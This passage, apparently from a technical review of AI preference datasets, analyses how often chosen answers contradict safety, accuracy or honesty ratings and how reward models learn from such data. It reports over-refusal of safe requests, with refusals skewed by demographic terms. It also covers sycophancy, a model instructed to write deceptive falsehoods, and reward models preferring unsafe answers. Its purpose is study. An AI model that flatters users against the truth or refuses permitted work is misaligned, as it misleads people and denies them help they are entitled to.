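The researchers call the third group the "surface signal" and conclude that it explains slightly more of the preference than safety does, 51.6% against 48.3% when the three separate results are rescaled to add up to 100%. But the two groups overlap heavily. Adding the accuracy and harmlessness scores to the surface features raises the result by 0.143, from 0.588 to 0.731, and adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.180. Either group alone can explain the remaining variation, about 0.41, so the rescaled shares don't divide the preference into a safe part and a superficial part.

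"Surface" is also a questionable name for the group. An answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is incomplete and unsafe for the same reason. The clinician who cast the vote also rated clarity and completeness, so length is the only feature in the group that doesn't depend on the clinician's judgement.

Winning answers were longer on average, and 49.7% of long answers had a failing harmlessness score, compared with 22.6% of short ones. A preference for length could therefore produce contradictions. But hard questions probably get longer answers and more wrong ones, so these figures don't show that a longer answer to the same question is more dangerous.

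Refusals were too rare to affect many votes, which can explain the near-zero result for refusal and escalation without assuming that clinicians were indifferent to caution. They made up only about 1.5% of answers in the researchers' breakdown by case length. Refusal could matter much more in datasets built from dangerous requests, where one answer often refuses and the other complies.

### When the same person chooses and rates

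A clinician who has just decided that A is the better answer may score A generously on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The clinician may notice a fault in A and still be lenient about it, so this differs from missing an error.

A halo effect tends to turn contradictions into ties. Suppose A deserves a 0 for harmlessness and B deserves a +1, but the clinician likes how thorough A is and gives it a +1 for harmlessness too. The dataset then records the pair as uninformative when it should be a contradiction. Nobody has measured how many of the harmlessness ties in MOOVE are really contradictions, but if one in ten are, the true contradiction rate is 8.2%, about double the published figure.

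When an answer fails on accuracy or harmlessness, its scores on all the other criteria drop. This pattern fits a halo effect and honest, careful rating equally well, because a bad medical answer usually is bad in several ways. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, uses 30,049 rated responses to separate the quality people perceive across all attributes from the deviations specific to each attribute. In MOOVE, a researcher could similarly subtract a clinician's average score for an answer from its harmlessness score and check whether the remainder still helps predict the vote. This would not replace the contradiction rate, since an answer's harmlessness score can be the lowest of its scores and still be higher than its rival's harmlessness score.

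A second clinician who doesn't know which answer won could rate the pair instead. That would remove the halo effect but introduce ordinary disagreement between clinicians. Elhassan and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, and found it moderate for harmlessness and lower for accuracy. Some of the contradictions a second clinician found would therefore arise because the two clinicians judged the same answer differently.

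### Letting the ratings override the vote

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues refit the Bradley–Terry ranking after letting the harmlessness and accuracy scores override the vote. This adjustment can reverse a clinician's vote for an answer that the same clinician flagged as unsafe or inaccurate. Several conservative models moved up the ranking, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

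Contradictions on harmlessness or accuracy affect between 4.0% and 6.1% of the comparisons, depending on how much the two sets overlap. That can be enough to reorder the models, because neighbouring models in the original ranking are often too close to tell apart. If one comparison in twenty changes from a win to a loss, a model that wins 52% of its comparisons drops to 47%, which can move it down several places.

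The new ranking agrees better with the clinicians' safety scores because the researchers built those scores into it. To test whether it ranks safer models higher, they would need evidence other than the ratings, such as patient outcomes or a new set of cases that every model answers. The adjustment also does not correct the uneven case mix, and the researchers say the result is not a definitive safety leaderboard.

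### Separate choices on helpfulness and harmlessness

Two datasets from Peking University record more than one choice per pair. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the older one, *BeaverTails*, from questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, answered each question several times, and more than 70 crowdworkers judged the answers. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

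The helpfulness ranking deliberately ignores harm, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful. The harmlessness ranking always places a safe answer above an unsafe one. The larger of the two releases contains 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

BeaverTails ranks answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, with no overall label. If a developer uses the helpfulness ranking as the overall label, the contradiction rate for harmlessness is the share of pairs on which the two rankings disagree. There seems to be no published figure for this rate.

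Any such figure will contain a lot of noise. Crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. If every worker is equally likely to identify the safer answer and their mistakes are independent, 60.91% agreement implies that each worker is right about 73% of the time.

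Even if the safer answer in a dataset is always the better one overall, labeling errors can create apparent contradictions. If one worker says which answer is better, another says which is safer, and each is right 73% of the time, they will disagree on 39% of the pairs. A contradiction rate that combines labels from different people can be high even when nobody prefers a less safe answer for its other qualities. Collecting several labels per question would reduce this noise.

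*Safe RLHF* reports slightly better agreement when workers answered separate questions about helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) than when they answered a single combined question (61.65%). One would expect this if people can judge each value fairly well but weigh the values differently.

#### PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF, the later of the two datasets, has both combined choices and separate choices for each value on the same pairs. A researcher could quickly calculate how often the combined choice contradicts the harmlessness choice. Ji and colleagues don't report this rate, and nobody else seems to have published it.

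Agreement looks much higher here than in BeaverTails. It ranges from 82.3% between crowdworkers and OpenAI's GPT-4 to 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. Ji and colleagues don't split these figures by value, so we can't tell whether annotators agree as well on harmlessness as on helpfulness. The annotators also saw GPT-4's recommended labels and its analysis of each answer while they worked. Sharing this advice makes them more likely to agree, even when it is wrong, and more likely to overlook harms that GPT-4 overlooks.

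The dataset's prompts are another reason not to generalise from any rate calculated from it. Language models wrote 77.6% of them under instructions to produce harmful questions, and according to the annotation guidelines, safety often conflicts with accuracy, informativeness and instruction-following when the question is unsafe. In one published example, both answers explain how to break into a government database. The annotators marked the first as more helpful and the second as safer, but classified both as severely harmful. The guidelines require annotators to choose the safer answer even when both have the same severity, unless their content is highly similar.

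A contradiction in PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore mean that a person preferred one dangerous answer to another that was very slightly less dangerous. Kumar and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, classed 82.2% of the dataset's chosen answers as unsafe. That figure measures whether the chosen answers were safe in absolute terms, not whether they were less safe than the rejected ones, so it can't be used as a contradiction rate.

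### Scores for honesty, truthfulness and correctness

Unlike the datasets discussed so far, UltraFeedback includes a rating for honesty. Cui and colleagues built it from about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. They had GPT-4 score each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and give it an overall score. The honesty score mainly measures whether an answer expresses as much confidence as is justified.

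In the usual way of turning these scores into pairs, described in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the highest-scoring of the four answers becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. The rejected answer will often be worse on every value, so contradictions should be rarer than in pairs made from the two best answers. But the way the answers are generated makes contradictions more likely. Before a model writes its answer, it receives a randomly selected principle, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, so an answer written to be as helpful as possible can be paired with one written to be as honest as possible.

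A more basic problem is that some overall scores are wrong. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found hundreds of answers in UltraFeedback that had the top overall score of 10 but a strongly negative written critique from GPT-4. Selecting the best of four answers makes the problem worse. If one answer in a hundred wrongly has a 10, about 3.9% of prompts have at least one such answer among their four, and it will win or tie for first place. The resulting contradictions don't reflect GPT-4's priorities.

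Argilla ignored the overall score and averaged the four value ratings instead. This avoids the faulty scores, but high ratings on some values can still offset a low rating on another. An answer rated 2 for honesty and 5 on the other three values averages 4.25 and beats an answer rated 4 on everything. How often the overall label contradicts the honesty ratings in UltraFeedback therefore depends on which version of the label a developer uses, and no rate seems to have been published for either version.

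MultiPref would give a better estimate for human judgement. Four people, two crowdworkers and two with relevant expertise, judged each of its roughly 10,000 pairs both overall and on each value. A researcher could count how often an annotator's overall choice contradicts their own judgement of truthfulness, then repeat the count using another annotator's judgement of truthfulness. The second rate should be higher, partly because one annotator's overall preference can't influence another's judgement of truthfulness, and partly because annotators differ in their judgements anyway. Measuring how often annotators agree on truthfulness would help separate these causes. No one appears to have published either count.

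Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are less suitable. In HelpSteer2, several people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Nvidia later added overall preferences between the two answers to each prompt. Together, the scores and preferences allow a contradiction count for correctness. But the correctness score covers both errors and missing information, so a short answer without mistakes can score lower than a fuller one that contains a mistake. If the fuller answer is also preferred, the count will miss the loss of truthfulness. HelpSteer2 has no separate scores for honesty or safety. HelpSteer3's preference data is larger, with more than 40,000 pairs, but has only an overall preference for each pair and the annotators' written reasons for it. Someone would have to rate the answers or classify the reasons before counting contradictions.

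OpenAI's summarisation data is the closest match to the flood-barrier report example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected tens of thousands of choices between two summaries of the same online post. For evaluation, labelers also rated individual summaries from 1 to 7 on overall quality, coverage, coherence and accuracy (whether the facts match the post). Most of the training comparisons lack these separate ratings. A researcher could pair up rated summaries of the same post and count how often the summary with the better overall rating has the lower accuracy rating. The rate might be higher or lower among the choices that trained OpenAI's reward model. There seems to be no published rate for this dataset or for HelpSteer2.

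### The rates side by side

For datasets with no known published rate, the definition in this table is the one that the existing labels would support.

| Dataset | Value | Who rates the value | What counts as a contradiction | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOVE | Harmlessness | The clinician who chose | Chosen answer has a lower score, −2 to +2 | 4.0% |
| MOOVE | Accuracy | The clinician who chose | Same | 2.1% |
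| MOOVE | Uncertainty management | The clinician who chose | Same | 4.0% |
| MOOVE | Clinical reasoning | The clinician who chose | Same | 2.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Annotators with advice from GPT-4 | Combined choice goes to the less safe answer | None known |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | Crowdworkers | More helpful answer is the less harmless one | None known |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, truthfulness | GPT-4 | Chosen answer has a lower score, 1 to 5 | None known |
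| MultiPref | Truthfulness, harmlessness | Four annotators per pair | Overall choice goes to the answer marked worse | None known |
| HelpSteer2 | Correctness | Several annotators | Chosen answer has a lower score, 0 to 4 | None known |
| HelpSteer3 | None rated | – | Not possible without new ratings | – |
| OpenAI summaries | Accuracy | Labelers | Higher overall rating, lower accuracy rating | None known |

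Even if every row had a rate, averaging them would make little sense, because the treatment of ties alone can change a rate several times over. MOOVE's clinicians could give two answers the same harmlessness score, and did so in 42% of pairs. If they had been required to pick a safer answer every time, as PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators nearly always are, and had guessed whenever they saw no difference, half of those ties would have become contradictions, and the harmlessness rate would have been 25% instead of 4%.

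The choice of prompts matters just as much. The safe answer to a medical question is usually also the most useful one, whereas a request for help with a crime puts helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. Rates therefore don't transfer well between a dataset of everyday medical questions, such as MOOVE (4.0%), and one of dangerous requests, such as PKU-SafeRLHF.

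## Audits of datasets that record only an overall choice

Most preference datasets don't rate answers on values such as honesty or safety. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset stores only two replies and a choice. So does the data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. To find contradicting pairs in such data, auditors have to add the ratings afterwards. They have done this by reading the answers themselves, asking an LLM judge, and using software that looks for recurring differences between chosen and rejected answers.

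Counting contradictions requires rating both answers. Some audits rated only the chosen answer, and readers can easily mistake their figures for contradiction rates.

### Reading the answers by hand

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. This part makes up about 27% of the data, and its chosen answers are the replies that crowdworkers judged less harmful. The researchers read 400 conversations to settle on categories, then classified a random sample of 4,200 from the roughly 42,000 chosen answers.

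| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the topic is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Talks nonsense, repeats the question, or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or voices harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

The researchers write that people chose the harmful answers only because the alternative was worse. That is probably true of most of these pairs, but they can't confirm it from the audit because they classified each chosen answer without regard to the rejected one. Workers sometimes entered the wrong choice, so a few of the 43.7% may well be contradicting pairs. The researchers also did all the reading themselves and classified each conversation only once, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

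Some of the prompts were very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. The researchers sorted the prompts into ten topics, one of which was "irrelevant" and included questions such as whether time flows only forwards. A pair built on such a question is probably uninformative about harmlessness, although developers use the dataset for safety training.

The many unhelpful answers could also teach a model to be unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three small, older models on the helpfulness part alone and on the full dataset. GPT-2 refused about 0.1% of requests, safe or unsafe, after training on the helpfulness part. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61.2% of unsafe requests and 33.7% of safe ones that resembled unsafe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, up from 0.1%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry",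 so they may have counted some confused answers as refusals.

Over-refusal also depended on who the question was about. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans, but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness part. When the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, GPT-2's refusal rate fell to 23.2% for safe requests, but it also fell to 49.2% for unsafe ones. Pythia, another of the three models, refused slightly more safe requests than before.

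Choosing a refusal over a slur is always correct, but a model trained on many such choices can learn to refuse questions that mention the targeted group. An audit that checks pairs one by one would miss this problem.

### Asking a language model to judge the pairs

*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check 2,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The model assessed whether each chosen answer was honest, harmless and helpful, and whether it was better than the rejected one. It assigned one main reason to each pair that failed any of these checks.

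| Main fault | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is harmful | 194 | 9.74% |
| Chosen answer is unhelpful | 152 | 7.63% |
| Chosen answer is dishonest | 42 | 2.11% |
| Wrong answer chosen | 18 | 0.90% |

The published table also lists 92 pairs (4.62%) as "reasonable", which is inconsistent with the other rows. The judge found fault with 406 pairs, so about 80% of the sample should count as reasonable.

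Huang and colleagues conclude that the rankings are generally accurate, but the 0.90% misranking rate may be an underestimate. The judge was told which answer was chosen, which was rejected, and that the chosen one was closer to human preferences, and this may have biased the judge towards agreeing. Each pair was also limited to one reason, so a pair with a harmful chosen answer and a harmless rejected one could be recorded as "harmful" instead of misranked. If all 406 faulty pairs were also misranked, the rate would be about 20%. The 0.90% covers preference as a whole, so it isn't a contradiction rate for honesty or for harmlessness.

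The 2.11% figure for dishonesty also doesn't measure how often the chosen answer is less honest than the rejected one. In the published example, a user asks whether a businessman lives in a wealthy area. The chosen answer is a guess based on the location of his firm's headquarters, and the rejected answer is a claim that all the neighbours are wealthy. Neither has any real basis, but the chosen answer is at least presented as a guess.

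The harmfulness figures from the two audits, 43.7% and 9.74%, are closer than they look because Chehbouni and colleagues read only the harmlessness part of the dataset. If the chosen answers in the rest were all harmless, their 43.7% would be about 11.8% of the whole dataset.

### What the PiKacHHU counts imply

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. The resulting dataset, PiKacHHU, contains 10,931 pairs, or 11.8% of the original number.

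The researchers explain that they discarded so much because 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF are safe. A contradiction on this two-step scale requires an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected answer in the same pair, so neither figure is a contradiction rate.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs are like that, but its other figures are enough to work it out. The filter discards a pair if the chosen answer is unsafe, if the rejected answer is safe, or both. Adding the share of unsafe chosen answers to the share of safe rejected answers therefore counts each discarded pair once, except for the contradicting pairs, which it counts twice. So

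contradicting share = chosen unsafe + rejected safe − discarded

In PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept 6,962 of 43,452 pairs, or 16.02%, and discarded 83.98%. In HH-RLHF they kept 3,969 of 49,388, or 8.04%, and discarded 91.96%. This gives

PKU-SafeRLHF: 82.2 + 2.1 − 83.98 = 0.32%

HH-RLHF: 6.6 + 87.2 − 91.96 = 1.84%

The other combinations follow by subtraction.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF (single-turn) |
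|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The last row amounts to roughly 140 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 900 in HH-RLHF. The paper rounds its percentages to one decimal place, so each result could be off by 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that the filter removed pairs only because of the two safety labels. If it removed some safe-over-unsafe pairs for another reason, such as duplication, the true contradicting share is higher by the share of pairs removed for that reason.

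Errors by the judge could matter more, because a low error rate in a large group of pairs can produce more errors than a small group has pairs. If 1% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in the "unsafe, unsafe" row really had a safe rejected answer, the contradicting share would rise from 0.3% to 1.1%. Kumar and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's verdicts on other answers by hand. Of the 100 answers the judge had called unsafe, one was safe, and of the 100 it had called safe, 13 were unsafe. The second kind of error is the bigger concern for HH-RLHF, where the judge called both answers safe in most pairs.

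A finer scale would reveal more contradictions, because in 81.9% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both answers are unsafe and the judge's labels don't show which is worse. The chosen answer may, for example, be the one with more detailed instructions for a crime.

With ties excluded, leaving only pairs in which the judge rated one answer safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe answer was chosen about 2% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 19% of the time in HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF has the more alarming headline figure, but its labels almost always favour the safer answer in these pairs. The higher rate in HH-RLHF is not very surprising, since many of its workers were asked only which reply was more helpful. Kumar and colleagues describe all of its labels as helpfulness judgements, which overlooks the harmlessness part of the dataset, and they don't report separate counts for the two parts.

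Their published examples don't represent the headline figures well. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they show a user who wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The chosen answer suggests where to hide it, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. If the judge agreed with the researchers' reading, this pair belongs to the 0.3% and is weak evidence about the other chosen answers in the 82.2%. For HH-RLHF, a user asks for a senator's home address. The rejected answer refuses, and the chosen one replies, "Sure, what's your question?" This reply sounds willing but gives no address, so a judge could reasonably call both answers safe.

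A judge's own biases can also enter the data. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares a judge's labels with labels from another procedure on a matched set of 443 pairs. Models trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of harmless requests, against 40.5% for models trained on the other labels. Both groups refused about 85% of toxic requests, so the additional refusals did not make the models safer.

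### Discovering the differences automatically

A reader or a judge looks for faults that the auditor thought of in advance. Movva and colleagues developed a method that instead starts from the pairs and identifies which differences between the answers are associated with being chosen. They applied it to seven datasets, after removing prompts that have an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions.

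The researchers first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they then train a separate sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from a small set of features. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, and "sparse" means that it may use only a few features at a time. Each autoencoder here has 32 features and uses about four per pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of some quality and negative when B does. This training does not use the votes.

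The features begin as numbers without descriptions. To describe one, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs for which the feature has a high value and ask what distinguishes the answers. They repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs better fits each description. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values, and drop the feature if even that match could be due to chance.

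The last step relates each feature to the votes with a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. Refusals tend to be short and many voters like long answers, so without the length term, refusals could look unpopular merely because they are brief. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning how much more or less often an answer wins when it has the feature and its rival of equal length doesn't.

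| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
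| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |

On LMArena, refusing affects votes more than any other feature. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the answers, a gap of 31 points means that the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF show the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, refusal beats compliance when the request is violent or illegal. The PKU-SafeRLHF result is consistent with the 2% derived above from the PiKacHHU counts. A developer who mixes LMArena votes with either of the other datasets is therefore training on opposite preferences about refusal.

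#### Is an unpopular refusal a contradiction?

A vote against a refusal produces a contradicting pair for safety when the refusal was correct, as with a request for sexual content about a child. Voters are right to punish a model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process. The 31 points cover both kinds of refusal. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs with the highest values and found mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, which voters nearly always rejected in favour of the unsafe answer. They don't say how far down the list this pattern continues.

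The feature also covers more than its name suggests. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. If those refusals were rejected about two-thirds of the time, the rejected answer would be a refusal in roughly 6% of pairs, and some of those refusals would be unnecessary.

Answers that avoided sexual content were still at the same disadvantage after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Dislike of refusals therefore isn't the only cause, and at least some voters seem to want the content itself.

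These effects are correlations, and the name of a feature can suggest the wrong explanation. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, mentioning sustainability is associated with a win rate 34 points lower. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the reason. In the examples, the answers bring up sustainability when someone has asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website, and annotators probably objected to the irrelevance. A reward model trained on these choices may penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

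The same problem affects honesty in HH-RLHF. Annotators marked down answers that express uncertainty or deflect, which may be fair if the model could have answered. Movva and colleagues warn that a model might learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. The feature groups an honest "I don't know" with an evasive reply, so it can't show how many of these pairs are contradictions.

#### How much the features capture

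The method predicts votes from only about four active features per pair. The researchers compared it with a reward model trained on the same data, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF is therefore missing from the list of features, so a weak or absent feature is poor evidence that the dataset lacks the corresponding problem.

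Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues hadn't used these explanations, so the features could be checked against them. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the votes. The researchers compared the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 had a statistically significant link to the votes, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier method. None of the earlier method's features revealed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

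The method is best suited to finding differences in tone, topic and willingness to answer. It detects losses of faithfulness poorly, because the invented budget sentence in summary A would barely change the embedding, and no step compares the summary with the report.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

To test whether the pairs identified by the refusal feature affect training, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs, starting with those where the feature was strongest. They then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on the original and the altered data. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must score a good answer above three worse ones, so guessing gets 25% right.

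The model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right. A score so far below chance means the model had learned to prefer the wrong answers. After 1,000 swaps, accuracy was 46.2%. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

The two LMArena releases contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the researchers changed only a small fraction of the data. The large effect fits the theory's prediction about clustered contradictions, because the swapped pairs all concern the same kind of request. Swapping 1,000 randomly chosen pairs would presumably have had very little effect.

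The relabelled model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers trained no chat model against either reward model, so the gain shows a change in scoring, and it is unknown how much safer a chatbot would become. They also give no separate figure for needless refusals. They picked the pairs by the strength of the feature and did not check each one by hand, so some of the swaps may have rewarded a refusal that voters were right to reject.

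#### The effect on model rankings

LMArena is better known for ranking models than for training them. It uses Elo scores, a system from chess in which a model gains points by beating its rivals. Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the 1,000 votes reversed, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A model that gained 112 points would be expected to win 66% of its contests against a rival it had previously been level with.

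Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most, which the researchers take as a sign that these models refuse less often. Like the adjusted ranking of medical models by Elhassan and colleagues, the new ranking rewards caution by construction, so it isn't independent evidence of which model is safer. But it shows that a few votes against refusals can strongly affect a public ranking, which gives developers competing for a place on it a reason to make their models refuse less.

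### Testing a fixed list of traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) take a more direct approach in *Feedback Forensics*, starting with a list of traits such as "is more factually correct" or "makes more confident statements". For each pair, an AI annotator marks which answer shows each trait more, or that both or neither show it. The researchers then compare these marks with the human votes.

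Their measure, called strength, is relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. Cohen's kappa measures how far the marks agree with the votes beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if the answer with more of the trait always wins, 0 if it wins half the time, and −1 if it always loses.

In 10,000 English conversations from LMArena, the traits that bear on honesty and safety had these strengths:

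| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More factually correct | +0.11 |
| More confident | +0.10 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |

Voters favour correct answers and confident ones to about the same degree. When confidence and correctness don't go together, the preference for confidence could produce pairs in which the chosen answer is less honest, but the strengths of these preferences don't show how often that happens. Voters also favour longer answers (+0.16), and the measure doesn't control for length, so the apparent preference for correct answers could partly be a preference for longer ones.

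The −0.05 for refusals agrees with the 31-point gap that Movva and colleagues found, although it looks much smaller. With the answers in random order, that gap is equivalent to a kappa of −0.31. Multiplying this by 16%, the share of pairs in which their refusal feature is active, gives −0.05. Both teams used the same release of LMArena conversations, so the agreement is more a check on the methods than a second piece of evidence.

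Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, where several kinds of annotator judged the same pairs. All of them favoured longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI annotators may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, a developer who replaces experts with an AI annotator will collect labels that depend more on length.

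A strength can't be read as a contradiction rate either. Leaving tied votes aside, if r is the relevance of a desirable trait and s its strength, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has less of the trait is

(r − s) / 2

For factual correctness on LMArena, s is 0.11. If the AI annotator saw a difference in correctness in 20% of pairs, the less correct answer was chosen in 4.5% of all pairs. If it saw a difference in 60%, the share is 24.5%. A dataset can therefore favour accuracy on average and still contain many pairs in which the less accurate answer was chosen. Findeis and colleagues have released their annotations, so a researcher could directly count the pairs in which the AI annotator judged the chosen answer less correct.

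## Experiments on why people and AI judges choose the worse answer

Dataset audits can show that confident answers tend to be chosen more often, but those answers may also be longer, clearer or more often right. To separate these qualities, researchers write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one respect, or measure many qualities at once and estimate the effect of each. Some experiments include answers the researchers know are false. A rater who picks one either missed the error or gave more weight to another quality.

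### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did much of the early work on whether annotators reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these comparisons. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

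Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of which answer won, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The regression holds truthfulness constant, so it shows that people prefer agreement when two answers are equally true, but not that they would choose a less truthful answer to get it.

To test this directly, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A model wrote one paragraph correcting each misconception and another defending it. Five crowdworkers per pair chose the better paragraph without looking anything up. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

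This test was deliberately difficult. The researchers told the model to deceive its readers and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, so few real preference pairs will contain such polished falsehoods. Some of the misconceptions are also debatable. For example, some research supports one of the harder ones, that clock changes lead to more heart attacks and car crashes.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the users in preference data were right, since agreeing with a correct user is good behaviour. They had a language model judge the validity of each user's claim and rate how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 to 6. Ties were the most common result. Among the other pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

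The table shows how much more often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

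Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators like agreement and so teach models to flatter. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, where the preference is weak or absent when the user is wrong on a moral question, but it fits LMArena poorly. The largest gap in LMArena, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims, and the overall gap rises from 7.8 points when little is at stake to 16.3 when a lot is. The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, because the paper lists any group with more than 100 examples, and with only 100 the margin of error would be about 13 points either way.

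Shapira and colleagues suspected that a bias towards agreement would be worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, as LMArena voters do. The LMArena figures are consistent with this, but they can't confirm it because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

#### When people talk to a sycophantic assistant

In studies where people talk to an assistant themselves, they clearly prefer agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was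 chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

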